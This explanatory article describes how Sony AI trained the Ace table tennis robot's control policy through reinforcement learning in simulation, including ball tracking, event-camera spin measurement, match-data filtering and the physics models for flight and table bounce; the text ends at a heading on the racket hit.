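# How Sony AI trained the control policy of its Ace table tennis robot

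## The robot, the game and the basic ideas of reinforcement learning

Ace is a robot arm that plays table tennis. Sony AI, the artificial intelligence research division of the Japanese electronics group Sony, built it to play full matches against strong human opponents under the sport's official rules. The team described Ace in the journal *Nature* in April 2026, and Sony AI (2026) announced it as the first known autonomous system that can compete with elite and professional players. According to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), a press summary of the work, the five elite opponents each had over ten years of experience and trained about 20 hours a week on average, while the two professionals played in the Japanese professional league. Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both matches against the professionals. A neural network controls its strokes during rallies,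 and a separate search produces its serves. The network learned the strokes in a computer simulation of the game through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

### Speed and spin

In expert play the ball moves faster than 20 metres per second, according to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* website. *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis* (Conti, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper end of 35 m/s. A table is 2.74 metres long, so a ball at a steady 20 m/s would cross it in about 0.14 seconds. The receiver has somewhat longer than that, because air resistance and the bounce slow the ball and players often stand well behind the table. Popular Science still estimates the time at less than half a second in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*. In that time the receiver has to work out where the ball is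 going and hit it with the racket at a suitable angle and speed.

Spin makes the first part of that job much harder. Players use it to bend the ball's path and to deceive the opponent. In *Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation*, Hu, Schilling and colleagues (2026) cite rallies with spin of up to 9,000 turns a minute. Researchers usually give spin as an angular velocity in radians per second. One turn is about 6.28 radians, so the maximum of 1,000 rad/s that Conti and colleagues cite is roughly 160 turns a second. The ball has a radius of 2 centimetres, so at 1,000 rad/s its surface moves at 20 m/s relative to its centre, as fast as a hard shot.

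Spin changes how the ball flies and bounces. In flight, the air pushes a spinning ball at right angles to its direction of travel (the Magnus effect). When the ball hits the table, friction acts on its lowest point, and spin changes how fast and in which direction that point slides.

With topspin, the top of the ball turns in the direction of travel. The Magnus force then points down, so the ball dips. With the coefficients that Conti and colleagues fitted to match data, a ball that flies level at 10.5 m/s with 400 rad/s of topspin gets an extra downward push of about 70 per cent of its weight. This is why a player can hit a topspin shot very hard and still land it on the table. At the bounce, the bottom of the ball is turning backward, so the ball skids less and keeps more of its speed, or even gains some. In the idealised bounce formula that Conti and colleagues start from, with their values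 for friction and bounciness, a ball that arrives at 6 m/s forward and 3 m/s downward leaves the table at about 4.6 m/s forward if it has no spin, and at 7.2 m/s if it has 450 rad/s of topspin.

Backspin reverses the rotation, so the Magnus force points up and the ball falls more slowly than one with little spin. When the ball hits the table, friction pushes against its forward motion, and a ball with little forward speed can bounce back towards the net. By the same formula, 100 rad/s of backspin is enough to send back a ball moving at 1 m/s forward and 3 m/s downward. Heavy backspin also makes the ball come off the receiver's racket at a lower angle, and a receiver who does not compensate will put the return into the net.

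Pure sidespin is rotation about a vertical axis, like that of a spinning top. It curves the ball's flight to the left or right. In the idealised formula, it does not change the direction of the bounce, because the ball's lowest point lies on the axis and does not slide sideways. Rotation about the line of flight, like that of a rifle bullet, does not curve the flight but makes the ball kick sideways off the table. Real strokes mix all these types of spin, and the axis can point in any direction, so a robot needs to know the axis as well as the amount of spin.

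Most earlier table tennis robots avoided much of this difficulty. Researchers have built such robots since 1983, but according to Nature Asia, they often tested them against beginners or amateurs, with modified equipment that limited spin and speed. Popular Science gives Forpheus, a robot from the Japanese company Omron, as an example of a simplified game, in which designers used ball launchers, restricted movement or ignored spin. A match against an expert has none of these simplifications. A good opponent also looks for shots that the robot handles badly and plays more of them, so a small weakness can decide a match even if it rarely matters in ordinary rallies.

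### The robot

Ace has eight joints. Two slide, which moves the arm quickly across the court, and six rotate. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, says in *Ping-pong robot Ace makes history by beating top-level human players* (Dunham, 2026) that a robot needs at least eight joints to play competitive shots. He says three position the racket, two angle it, and three set the pace and power of the shot. In training, the network therefore has to learn to coordinate eight motions at once, and many combinations of them can hit the same ball.

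Nine cameras around the court locate the ball, and three more, also mounted off the robot's arm, use steerable mirrors to measure its spin. The system takes 20.2 milliseconds from sensing to movement, compared with roughly 230 milliseconds for elite players, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026). Perception accounts for about half of the robot's delay, 10.2 milliseconds. A ball at 20 m/s travels 40 centimetres in 20.2 milliseconds and 4.6 metres, well over the length of the table, in 230 milliseconds. A human player therefore has to commit to much of a stroke by anticipating the ball, while Ace can keep correcting its swing as the ball approaches.

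Sony AI tried to make the contest fair by keeping the arm's speed and reach comparable to those of a skilled athlete, so that Ace would have to win by playing well. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told O'Brien (2026), in *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, that a superhuman table tennis machine would be "very easy" to build if it could simply fire the ball back faster than anyone could return it. John Billingsley, who helped to start robot table tennis in 1983, praised the achievement but was less impressed by the parity. He said that Sony had "used sledgehammer techniques" and that a two-eyed human had little chance against Ace's all-seeing cameras. His point about the sensing is fair, because Ace's results come from the trained network together with very fast perception, and they do not by themselves show how much each contributed.

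### Learning a stroke by trial and error

Dürr's reason for using reinforcement learning was that "there's no way to program a robot by hand to play table tennis." A programmer would need to write rules for every combination of speed, spin and placement, and for all eight joints at every moment of the swing. In reinforcement learning, the control policy instead improves through practice, guided by a score.

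Suppose an opponent hits a topspin ball towards the left side of the robot's half of the table. In training, the opponent, the ball and the robot are all part of a **simulation**, a program that calculates how the ball flies and bounces and how the arm responds to commands. The **policy** is the neural network that computes the robot's next movement from measurements of the ball and the robot's joints. Each movement is small, and moments later the policy receives new measurements and computes another. A full swing consists of many such steps.

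One complete attempt is an **episode**. In this example, it begins as the ball leaves the opponent's racket and ends when the robot's return lands on the table or the attempt fails. The **reward** is the score for what happened. In the simplest version, the policy gets 1 if the return lands on the opponent's side and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy moves the robot almost at random and nearly always gets 0, but occasionally the racket happens to be in the right place and the policy gets 1. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make similar movements more likely when a similar ball arrives. After enough episodes, the policy returns the ball reliably.

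In this simple scheme, the policy made a long series of small movements and received one number at the end, which is not enough to work out which movements helped. A swing might have started well and failed only because the racket was tilted too far back at the last moment. Many algorithms deal with this by training a second network, the **critic**, which estimates the total reward the policy will collect from a given situation onward if it makes a given movement. The critic is usually written as a function Q(s, a), where s is the situation and a is the movement.

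In the topspin example, the critic might put the value of tilting the racket forward at 0.7 and that of tilting it back at 0.2, because a topspin ball climbs off the racket and would fly past the end of the table if the racket faced upward. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards tilting forward without waiting for the end of the swing. The critic network learns alongside the policy network. Its estimates are worthless at first, but they improve as the algorithm compares them with the rewards that follow.

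The critic is used only during training, and the policy alone controls the robot in a match. The critic can therefore use information that no real robot would have. Sony AI gave Ace's critic the simulator's exact data on the ball but gave the policy only realistic sensor readings.

Dürr told Dunham that Ace learns by itself in simulation and not from watching people play. He gave this as a reason why the robot reacts differently from human players and creates surprising situations. The team does, however, start the simulated practice from moments in recorded human games, as Sony AI explains. The recordings give the policy realistic balls to return, but it has to learn how to return them without copying human strokes.

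### Why the practice took place in simulation

Learning by trial and error requires a very large number of trials. According to Popular Science, Ace trained on millions of virtual rallies. On a real table, one million attempts, one every five seconds, would take about 58 days of nonstop play, and a person or machine would have to send each ball. A simulation can run faster than real time, and many copies can run at once.

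The errors a policy makes during training are a bigger problem than the hours training takes. An untrained policy moves the arm in fairly arbitrary directions, and this arm can return a ball at up to 19.6 m/s, close to a table and across the net from a person. A bad movement in simulation wastes a little computing time. On the real robot, it could break the arm or injure someone, and Conti and colleagues call real-world training "prohibitively expensive and unsafe". Moving training into software did not remove the danger. Spranger recalled in Sony AI's account that the first people to play against the robot wore helmets, pads and glasses, and that the team removed some of this gear only as it validated the robot and obtained safety certification.

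Ace's simulated training was not unusual. Bi, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot*, describe the approach as common in table tennis robotics because it is safe, scalable and efficient. The drawback is that the policy learns from the simulator's physics, including any errors. If simulated balls dip a little too early or leave the racket a little too slowly, the policy learns strokes that suit those balls and plays the same strokes on a real table. Engineers call this mismatch between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap. It matters more in a competitive game than in most robot tasks because the opponent benefits from finding the shots where the mismatch is worst.

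### From juggling to professional opponents

Ace was one of the first projects Sony AI began after its founding in 2020. Spranger remembers that the project started with no staff and no office, and that Dürr was the first person he recruited for it. The robot's first task was to juggle a ball. It then played cooperative rallies, in which a human partner tried to keep the ball in play, and later competitive games against increasingly strong opponents. One of them, the table tennis coach Yamato Kawamata, has been playing against Ace since late 2023.

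In 2022, while this work was going on, Sony AI presented GT Sophy, a reinforcement learning agent that drove at a superhuman level in the racing game *Gran Turismo*. GT Sophy is Ace's direct forerunner and the source of the idea of giving the critic extra information. It had the large advantage of training and racing in the same virtual world, so it had no sim-to-real gap to cross. Dürr had seen this kind of critic work in GT Sophy but did not expect it to work on a real machine.

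The order of the steps was also useful because stronger opponents hit faster balls with more spin, and recordings of those balls let the team correct its physics models. Sony AI describes a cycle in which better models produced a more competitive robot, which could then play at higher speeds and collect data that it could not collect before. The matches in the *Nature* article took place in April 2025, fairly late in this process, which continued afterwards. Ace first beat a professional in December 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that it won matches against seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026. By then the team had also fitted stronger motors and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds, but it attributes most of the improvement to retraining.

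## Recording real play: ball tracking, spin measurement and match data

The team used recordings of real play mainly to supply starting ball states for the policy's simulated practice shots and to fit the physics models that move the simulated ball. The policy trained only in simulation, and Sony AI quotes the *Nature* article as saying that it transfers "without additional fine-tuning on the real system". A match could therefore improve the policy only indirectly, by changing the simulator or the starting ball states before the next round of training.

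A ball state is the ball's position, velocity and spin at one moment, each with three components, for nine numbers in total. A simulator can calculate the rest of the flight from these numbers. An engineer can work out how a bounce changed the ball's motion by comparing the states just before and just after it. Errors in the recording affect both uses. If the recorded spin is too low, the simulated practice ball will curve less than the real one did, and a formula fitted to the same flight will overestimate the curve produced by each unit of spin.

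### Measuring position

Each of the nine ordinary cameras around the court takes 200 pictures a second. Software finds the ball in each picture by its colour and shape, according to *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026). One picture gives only the ball's direction from that camera, but the lines of sight from two or more cameras cross at the ball's position (triangulation). With nine cameras, enough views usually remain when the player or the robot blocks some. Hu and colleagues put the accuracy at about 3 millimetres over a volume 14 metres long, 7 metres wide and 5 metres high, which leaves room for players who retreat far behind the table.

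The cameras have to take their pictures at the same instant, because a ball at 20 m/s moves 2 centimetres in a millisecond, and a small difference in timing between two cameras could cause an error much larger than 3 millimetres. To avoid this, the team used a single pulse, sent 200 times a second, to synchronize the nine cameras, the three spin cameras and the robot's motors, as Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*. The common clock also makes the recordings more useful, because a record of a racket hitting a ball is of little use unless it gives the positions of both at the same moment.

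The software calculates the ball's velocity from successive positions because the cameras do not measure it directly. Two positions are not enough, because they are only 5 milliseconds apart and a 3-millimetre error in one changes the calculated speed by 0.6 m/s. The tracking software that Hu and colleagues describe therefore starts from the first few positions of each flight and uses a flight model to predict where the ball will go next.

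Each measurement also arrives late, by about 10 milliseconds in the system that played the April 2025 matches. Hu and colleagues give 7.5 milliseconds for the position measurements in their own tests, possibly because they count fewer of the steps between exposure and output. The delay is a handicap in a rally because the robot has to act on slightly old information. It does little harm to the recordings, since the shared pulse fixes the time of each picture.

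### Measuring spin

Spin is harder to record. An official ball is plain apart from its printed logo, so the logo's movement is the only visible sign of rotation. In a picture wide enough to cover the court, the ball is only a few pixels across. A rate of 200 pictures a second is also too low. At 9,000 turns a minute, the ball makes three quarters of a turn between pictures, which leaves the logo exactly where a quarter turn in the opposite direction would. A calculation from such pictures could get both the amount and the direction of the spin wrong.

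Some earlier systems inferred spin from the curve of the ball's path. Hu and colleagues object that this requires very accurate positions and a well-calibrated model of the air forces, and that it often leaves the spin axis uncertain. Rotation about the line of flight, for example, does not curve the path. Inferring spin this way would also have been circular for Ace's developers, because they wanted to use measured spin to fit their formulas for the air forces, and the inference would have relied on those same formulas.

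The team instead built a device called the gaze control system, which follows the ball in close-up. Its sensor is an event camera, in which each pixel sends its own signal, timed to within microseconds, when the brightness at that point changes. An ordinary camera instead records whole pictures at fixed intervals. The edge of the logo sets off a trail of these pixel signals, called events, as it moves across the view, with very little blur.

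The event camera's telephoto lens has a field of view of about 1.8 degrees, which covers a patch 9 centimetres wide at a distance of 3 metres. The 4-centimetre ball fills much of that patch and would leave it almost at once if the line of sight stayed fixed. Two small motor-driven mirrors, one for each direction, redirect the line of sight to follow the ball. They are light enough to make a small correction in 0.4 milliseconds. A liquid lens with electrically adjustable focus keeps the ball sharp as its distance changes. Ball positions from the nine cameras guide the mirrors and the liquid lens. A neural network also locates the ball in the event camera's own view so that the software can correct any remaining offset.

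The moving mirrors also help to separate the ball's spin from its flight. In a fixed camera's view, the whole ball moves, and its outline triggers events unrelated to its spin. When the mirrors keep the ball centred, most events come from the markings on its surface. Hu and colleagues tested this by recording 30 shots from a ball-throwing machine with their device and a fixed, wide-angle event camera side by side. With the fixed camera, two methods had average spin-axis errors of 60 and 89 degrees, and two others could not improve on their initial guess. With the tracked view, the team's best method had average errors of 2.1 per cent in the amount of spin and 5.4 degrees in the axis. However, these balls were covered in dots, which gave the camera more to track than a single logo would.

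That best method is a form of **contrast maximization**, which finds the spin by trial. Each event has a place in the image and a time. The software first assigns the event to the corresponding point x on the surface of a sphere. It then assumes a spin ω and turns every point back by the angle through which the ball would have rotated since a reference moment:

x′ = R(−ω Δt) x

Here Δt is the time between the reference moment and the event, R is the rotation, and x′ is the point's position on the ball at the reference moment. If the assumed spin is right, all the events from one edge of the logo land in the same place and form a sharp image; otherwise, the image is smeared. Suppose the true spin is 300 rad/s and the software has 10 milliseconds of events. An assumed spin of 250 rad/s about the right axis would leave the latest events from an edge half a radian, or 29 degrees, away from the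 earliest ones. The software measures sharpness by counting the events in each small area of the sphere and calculating the variance of the counts, then chooses the spin with the highest variance.

Earlier researchers did this on a flat image of the ball, where events crowd together near the edge and can make the image look sharp even when the spin estimate is wrong. Hu and colleagues compared the flat and spherical versions on balls that a motor turned at a known rate, mostly table tennis balls but also golf balls, tennis balls and baseballs. Average errors were 8.2 per cent and 5.0 degrees for the flat version, and 1.2 per cent and 1.5 degrees for the spherical one. The spherical version took about 37 milliseconds per estimate, which is acceptable for analysing recordings but too slow for a rally, where a ball at 20 m/s flies more than 70 centimetres in that time.

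For live play, the team trained a neural network to reproduce the slow method's spin estimates. They used the slow method to label 3,969 recordings of single flights, from a ball thrower and from elite-level matches, and trained the network on 2,233 of them. From 15 milliseconds of events, the network estimates the spin and the uncertainty of that estimate, which rises when the logo is out of sight. The network tended to underestimate high spin, probably because it had few examples of it. A further step therefore keeps the network's estimate of the axis, tests many spin rates at once, and uses the one that gives the sharpest image if that image is sharper than the one from the network's own estimate. Three gaze control systems view the ball from different positions, and the software uses the least uncertain of their estimates. It also averages up to 45 recent estimates, assuming that spin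 stays constant between contacts.

Hu and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the live system produces 750 estimates a second with a latency of 3 milliseconds. Its spin estimates differed from the slow method's by an average of 8.8 per cent in magnitude and 6.4 degrees in axis. For a topspin ball at 450 rad/s, the magnitude error would be about 40 rad/s, and the axis error would make about 50 rad/s of the topspin look like sidespin or another kind of rotation.

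These averages cover only the half of the test predictions with the lowest uncertainty. The live system also gives uncertain estimates less weight, so leaving them out matters less than it otherwise would, but the figures still do not describe the average prediction. The standard deviations, 12.4 per cent and 6.7 degrees, are larger than the averages, so some estimates were much worse, and errors grew at the higher spins used in professional play. The errors were measured against the slow method's estimates because nobody can directly measure the true spin of an ordinary ball in a match. The most common cause of failure was a hidden logo. In 2.2 per cent of 2,642 flights from seven elite matches, or about 58 flights, the logo was out of sight for more than half the time.

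### The 277-game dataset

With these instruments, Conti and colleagues assembled the data for their 2026 physics models. The dataset covers 277 games that Ace played against amateur, elite and professional players. The team divided the games at each contact and obtained almost 58,000 flights, almost 25,000 bounces on the table and 11,000 hits by the robot's racket. It used the flights to fit the formulas for the air forces, and the bounces and hits to fit those for the table and the racket. (For a separate network that predicts the ball's path, Bi and colleagues recorded more than 100,000 other trajectories.)

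The robot made all 11,000 racket contacts. To work out how a racket affected a ball, the team needs the motion of both, and it can calculate the motion of the robot's racket from sensors in the robot's joints. This calculation is inexact because it treats the arm as rigid. Conti and colleagues estimate that it can be off by about 8 millimetres in the racket's position and 0.7 degrees in its angle. The contacts also cover only one combination of ball, blade and rubber, so a different rubber might need new measurements.

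The models behind the April 2025 matches came from a different, earlier dataset, so the policy in the *Nature* article did not learn from the 277 games. The games show how the team worked and what it had learned by mid-2026.

Match recordings contain errors because a player may block the cameras' view, the robot may vibrate, or a label may put a contact at the wrong moment. Conti and colleagues removed flights for which the spin estimate had a low confidence score. They also removed flights in which the measured positions differed from the fitted flight model by a root-mean-square error of more than 20 millimetres. This error is a kind of average that gives extra weight to large deviations.

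The second filter uses the model to decide which data are good enough to judge the model. A flight that fits badly may be a faulty recording, but it may also be a correct recording of something the model gets wrong. If the filter removes flights of the second kind, the model's errors will look smaller than they are in real play. Conti and colleagues justify the filter by saying that flights above the limit correspond to labelling errors and generally not to discrepancies between the model and the observations. This is plausible, because if a label puts a bounce 20 milliseconds too late, the supposed flight contains a sudden change of direction that no formula for air forces can reproduce.

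The limit is also high enough that the filter probably had little effect on the reported median error. The new model's median error is 8.1 millimetres, and the filter removed only flights with errors at least about two and a half times as large. Removing a few extreme cases changes a median little. If the filter had removed the worst 5 per cent of flights, for example, the reported median would be the 47.5th percentile of the full set, which is probably only slightly lower than the true median.

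However, the paper does not report how many flights the filter removed or whether anyone checked a sample of them by hand. It also does not describe a separate set of games for testing. The filter may have favoured the new model in the comparison with older ones. On the filtered flights, the median error was 15.8 millimetres for a widely used model from 2011, 9.7 for the model behind the *Nature* article and 8.1 for the new model. If the filter used the new model's fit, it would have removed flights that the new model described badly but kept flights that the older ones described badly. This could exaggerate the improvement somewhat, especially the small one from 9.7 to 8.1, but it is unlikely to account for the whole drop from 15.8.

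The filter is more likely to have hidden rare failures, which a good opponent could exploit, than to have caused the improvement in the median. The published errors are best read as errors on clean, correctly labelled flights.

### Practice shots from recorded play

The team needs only one moment from each recorded flight for the practice shots. For example, the simulator can start with the ball's state just after a player's stroke and calculate the flight and bounce with its own formulas while the policy tries to return the ball. On its project website, Sony AI does not give the number of recorded states or say whether the team varies them.

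Recorded starting states work better than random ones because speed, direction and spin are related in real strokes. A very fast ball usually needs topspin to land on the table, and a player who wants heavy backspin has to give up some speed. If a program drew the nine numbers independently, many of the balls would miss the table and many others would be shots that nobody plays, so the policy would spend much of its practice on balls it will never face. However, using recorded states makes the practice depend on which opponents the robot has already played.

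Some researchers replay whole recorded flights instead. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), the simulator replays 100 recorded trajectories of balls from a launcher, so the policy trains with the noise of the real tracking system. A replayed ball also approaches the robot correctly even if the simulator's flight formulas are wrong, whereas any error in the formulas affects Ace's practice balls from the start. But simulating the flight provides the exact ball state at every moment, which no recording can provide and which Ace's critic needs during training.

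Mukai and colleagues also checked their model of the robot's joints against about 62 seconds of recorded strokes from a session with a real player. Torrente and colleagues recorded people tossing a ball with one arm and adapted the movement for the robot's serves. Ace imitates people only in the serve, which the policy does not control.

### The loop between matches and retraining

Each round of matches can improve the next policy. A policy trained in a more accurate simulator returns more balls on the real table, so opponents have to hit faster, with more spin or closer to the edges to win a point. The cameras record those shots, and the team can use them to fit its formulas over a wider range of speeds and spins and add them to the practice shots. Better sensing also helps, because cleaner measurements reveal smaller errors in the simulator's physics.

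The robot cannot get this information from easy games, however many it plays. Dürr told Sony AI that when the team and its opponents began to play harder smashes, they found that the ball descended sooner in the model than in reality, because the model overestimated the air's drag on very fast shots. The team had had little reason to notice this in slower games. Guilherme Maeda, who leads the work on serves and the evaluation of the robot, says that every player has a different style and that new opponents expose flaws that earlier ones did not.

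According to Sony AI, after April 2025 the team added shots to the practice set from the matches in the *Nature* article and from other internal assessments against professional players. It also used new match data to update all three physics models, for flight, table contact and racket contact. As the practice shots approached professional level, the policy had less time to react, so the team had to add a reward for getting into position early.

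Sony AI compared Ace's opponents and found that the professionals Ace played in 2026 hit the ball at about the same speed as the opponents of April 2025 but with substantially more spin. This suggests that the April 2025 matches alone would not have been enough, because a policy trained only on those shots would have had little experience of that much spin.

It is unclear how much the added shots contributed to Ace's later wins, because the team also enlarged the networks, changed the reward and fitted stronger motors, and Sony AI does not report a test in which only the practice shots changed. Mukai and colleagues think the present hardware could beat the top-ranked man in the world with more match data and further refinement of the policy, although they add that the best players' ability to adapt may make this difficult.

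## Building a simulator of the ball

The simulator has to calculate the ball's path from a single ball state. It uses three physics models, one each for flight, the bounce on the table and the hit by the racket. Errors accumulate from one model to the next. For example, a ball that dips too little in flight also lands too far back and bounces at too flat an angle.

According to Conti and colleagues, the most commonly used models come from a group at Nagoya University. In *Robotic table tennis based on physical models of aerodynamics and rebounds*, Nakashima, Ogawa and colleagues (2011) used them to plan a robot's strokes by working backwards from a target point to the velocity the ball needed after the hit, and then to the racket angle and velocity that would produce it. Sony AI uses similar formulas to simulate the ball forwards in time, and the policy learns its strokes by trial and error.

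Sony AI has improved these models twice. The team used the first improved version, called the *Nature* version here, for the policy that played in April 2025, and the second, called the June 2026 version, for later policies that played professionals. Conti and colleagues give the full formulas for the June 2026 version but only list the changes made in the *Nature* version.

Conti and colleagues model the ball with physical formulas, fit the parameters to data, and add learned corrections for the bounce and the racket hit. More detailed physics, such as fluid simulations of the air around the ball, would be much too slow for the number of shots that reinforcement learning needs. A neural network trained only on recordings would be fast, but they argue that such networks are unreliable on rare shots and on shots that an opponent deliberately makes awkward.

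### Flight

All three versions use the same equation for flight, with drag, the Magnus force and gravity:

m a = −½ C_D ρ A |v| v − C_M ρ V (v × ω) + m g

The ball has mass m, volume V, cross-sectional area A, velocity v, acceleration a and spin ω. The density of the air is ρ, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is drag, which acts against the direction of travel and, for a fixed C_D, grows with the square of the speed. The second is the Magnus force. The cross product v × ω is perpendicular to both the direction of travel and the spin axis. It is zero when the two are parallel, so a ball spinning like a rifle bullet, around its direction of travel, does not curve. The simulator calculates the acceleration, uses it to find the velocity and position a moment later, and repeats until the ball reaches the table or the racket.

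The versions differ in the drag coefficient C_D and the Magnus coefficient C_M, which set how strongly the air acts on the ball. *Racket Control and Spinning Ball Measurement for Table Tennis Robot*, a thesis from the Nagoya group, gives a C_D of 0.57 and a C_M of 0.068 for pure topspin, and a C_D of 0.44 and a C_M of 0.12 for pure backspin. These values depend on the direction of the spin but not on its rate or the ball's speed. Other researchers use a single constant for each force. *TT4D* (2026), which reconstructs table tennis games from single-camera video, uses constants equivalent to a C_D of about 0.50 and a C_M of about 0.075.

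Constants work only over a limited range because the airflow around the ball changes. Air follows the front of the ball, then breaks away from the surface and leaves a wake. A wider wake means more drag. Spin moves the points where the air breaks away, so the wake leaves at an angle and the air pushes the ball the other way. Two ratios largely determine this flow. The Reynolds number, 2vr/ν, measures the air's momentum relative to its viscosity, where r is the ball's radius and ν is the kinematic viscosity of air. The spin ratio, rω/v, is the speed of the ball's surface due to spin divided by the ball's flight speed.

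In the *Nature* version, the Magnus coefficient (C_M) depends on speed, while in the June version both it and the drag coefficient (C_D) depend on speed and spin. Conti and colleagues first found the C_D and C_M that best reproduced each recorded flight. Because a ball slows down as it flies, they assigned each flight one effective speed, an average weighted towards the faster part, where the forces are stronger. They then fitted curves through the results at several speeds and interpolated between them.

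The drag coefficient peaks and then dips as the spin ratio increases. At 12.5 m/s, it is 0.47 up to a spin ratio of 0.4, rises to 0.53 at 0.62, falls to 0.41 at 0.95 and settles at 0.48 from 1.3 upward. The Magnus coefficient falls steadily as spin increases until the spin reaches a threshold that depends on the speed, and then follows a flatter curve.

A 2.7-gram ball flying at 12.5 m/s with 250 rad/s of topspin has a spin ratio of 0.02 × 250 / 12.5 = 0.4, so its C_D is 0.47. With an air density of 1.2 kg/m³, the drag is about 0.055 newtons, which decelerates the ball at 20.5 m/s², roughly twice the acceleration due to gravity. Interpolating between the fitted speeds of 10.5 and 13.5 m/s gives a C_M of about 0.23. The Magnus force accelerates the ball downward at 10.8 m/s², slightly more than gravity does.

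The constants in *TT4D* give almost the same drag for this ball but less than a third of the Magnus effect. The table extends the comparison to higher spins at the same speed, with all values in m/s².

| Spin (rad/s) | Drag, constant coefficient | Drag, June version | Magnus, constant coefficient | Magnus, June version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 3.5 | 10.8 |
| 400 | 22.0 | 22.8 | 5.6 | 10.7 |
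| 600 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 8.3 | 11.5 |

With a constant coefficient, the bend grows in proportion to the spin. In the June version, it hardly changes between 250 and 600 rad/s, because the falling coefficient cancels most of the effect of the added spin. The Nagoya group fitted its constants to balls from a launching machine at about 5 to 7.5 m/s with 300 to 400 rad/s of spin. At those speeds and spins, the June formulas also give a C_M of roughly 0.1, so the old values were reasonable for those balls. They are far off for a fast ball with moderate spin. In the 250 rad/s example, the two models would place the ball about 15 centimetres apart after a fifth of a second.

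The June version is least certain at the highest speeds. The fitted drag curves stop at 17.5 m/s, and Conti and colleagues extend them in a straight line to about 30 m/s. They argue that such fast flights are too short for a small error in drag to matter much. This is reasonable for small errors, but the team had earlier noticed its model overestimating drag on hard smashes, so the extension needs checking against more fast shots. The coefficients are also uncertain at low speeds because the measurements are noisy, but the air has little effect on the ball's path at those speeds.

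The three models had median flight errors of 15.8, 9.7 and 8.1 millimetres, but the gains were larger on difficult flights. At the 75th percentile, the June version's error was 65 per cent lower than the 2011 model's and 28 per cent lower than the *Nature* version's.

These errors may understate those in the simulator. Conti and colleagues do not say how they chose the starting velocity of each flight for this comparison. If they fitted it to the whole flight, the fit would hide much of a model's error. In the example above, the two paths end 15 centimetres apart when they start with the same velocity, but adjusting the starting position and velocity of one path to fit the other reduces the typical distance between them to about 1 centimetre. The simulator cannot make this adjustment, because it has to calculate the flight forward from its start. For comparison, the Nagoya group predicted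 the landing points of topspin balls from their measured starting states with average errors of 8 to 11 centimetres, at speeds well below those of a match.

### The bounce on the table

The standard table model treats the ball as rigid and the bounce as instantaneous. The ball's vertical speed after the bounce is a fixed fraction of its vertical speed before, called the coefficient of restitution, e. In *Modeling of Rebound Phenomenon of a Rigid Ball*, Nakashima, Ogawa and colleagues measured e by dropping a ball and comparing its heights before and after the bounce. Their 25 measurements averaged 0.93.

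The horizontal part depends on the velocity of the ball's lowest point, v_T. For a ball that travels forward at speed v with topspin ω, this is v − rω. Friction acts against this motion and changes the ball's horizontal velocity by −α v_T, where

α = min(2/5, μ(1 + e) |v_z| / |v_T|)

Here v_z is the ball's vertical velocity and μ is the coefficient of friction. Nakashima and colleagues measured μ as 0.25 by pulling a weighted ball across the table with a spring balance, and Conti and colleagues use the same value.

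The second expression in the brackets applies when the ball slides for the whole contact. Friction then acts at full strength, which depends on how hard the ball presses on the table. If friction stops the sliding before the contact ends, the ball starts to roll, friction no longer changes its motion, and α is 2/5. This fraction follows from the ball being a hollow shell. Whenever friction changes the ball's forward speed by 1 m/s, it also changes the surface speed due to spin by 1.5 m/s, so the speed of the lowest point changes by 2.5 m/s in total. To bring that point to rest, friction therefore has to change the forward speed by two fifths of v_T.

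The two balls compared at the start both arrive at 6 m/s forward and 3 m/s downward. The ball without spin slides throughout the bounce. Friction can take only 1.4 m/s off its forward speed, so it leaves at 4.6 m/s with about 108 rad/s of topspin. The other ball arrives with 450 rad/s of topspin, so its surface turns at 9 m/s and its lowest point moves backward across the table at 3 m/s, slowly enough for friction to stop the sliding. This ball gains 1.2 m/s and leaves at 7.2 m/s with 360 rad/s of topspin. It is then rolling, because its surface also turns at 7.2 m/s.

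Cross (2002), in *Grip-slip behavior of a bouncing ball*, measured the forces on bouncing balls to find out whether the friction came from sliding, rolling or static friction. A ball without spin slides throughout the bounce if it arrives at a low angle. At steeper angles, real bounces are more complicated than the change from sliding to rolling that elementary models predict. The formula still worked well in the Nagoya group's tests. For six bounces with topspin or backspin, the thesis reports errors of 1 to 11 per cent in velocity and 1.5 to 10.5 per cent in spin, though those balls moved forward at only 2.6 to 4.1 m/s.

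The first weakness at match speeds is the fixed restitution. A table tennis ball is thin-walled, and a hard impact makes the shell buckle inward, which uses up energy. The *Nature* version already let restitution vary with speed. The formula in the June version is

e = 0.98 − 0.02 |v_z|

with the speed in metres per second. This gives 0.94 at 2 m/s and 0.90 at 4 m/s. The old constant of 0.93 corresponds to an impact at 2.5 m/s, in the middle of the range the Nagoya group tested. A high lob can come down at 6 m/s, where the formula gives 0.86. The ball then leaves the table at about 5.2 m/s instead of 5.6, and without air resistance the top of its bounce would be more than 20 centimetres lower. A policy trained with the constant would swing over the real ball, or hit it with the edge of the racket.

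In the June version, Conti and colleagues also added a correction for errors that remained after this change. They compared the formula's predictions with almost 25,000 recorded bounces and fitted small adjustments to the numbers that link the ball's motion before and after contact. They used Lasso regression, which penalizes large adjustments and sets many to exactly zero, leaving only those that clearly improve the fit. The adjustments apply along and across the ball's direction of travel, so the same bounce gets the same correction whichever way the ball is heading.

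Most of these corrections are small. For the ball without spin in the example, the correction raises the upward speed after the bounce from 2.76 to about 2.82 m/s. The corrections also reduce spin about the vertical axis by about 3 per cent at each bounce. The standard model leaves that spin unchanged because it assumes contact at a single point. Compared with both earlier versions, the June version reduced the median error by around 30 per cent for one horizontal component of velocity and around 20 per cent for the vertical component. The error in spin about the vertical axis fell by about 14 per cent.

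### The hit by the racket

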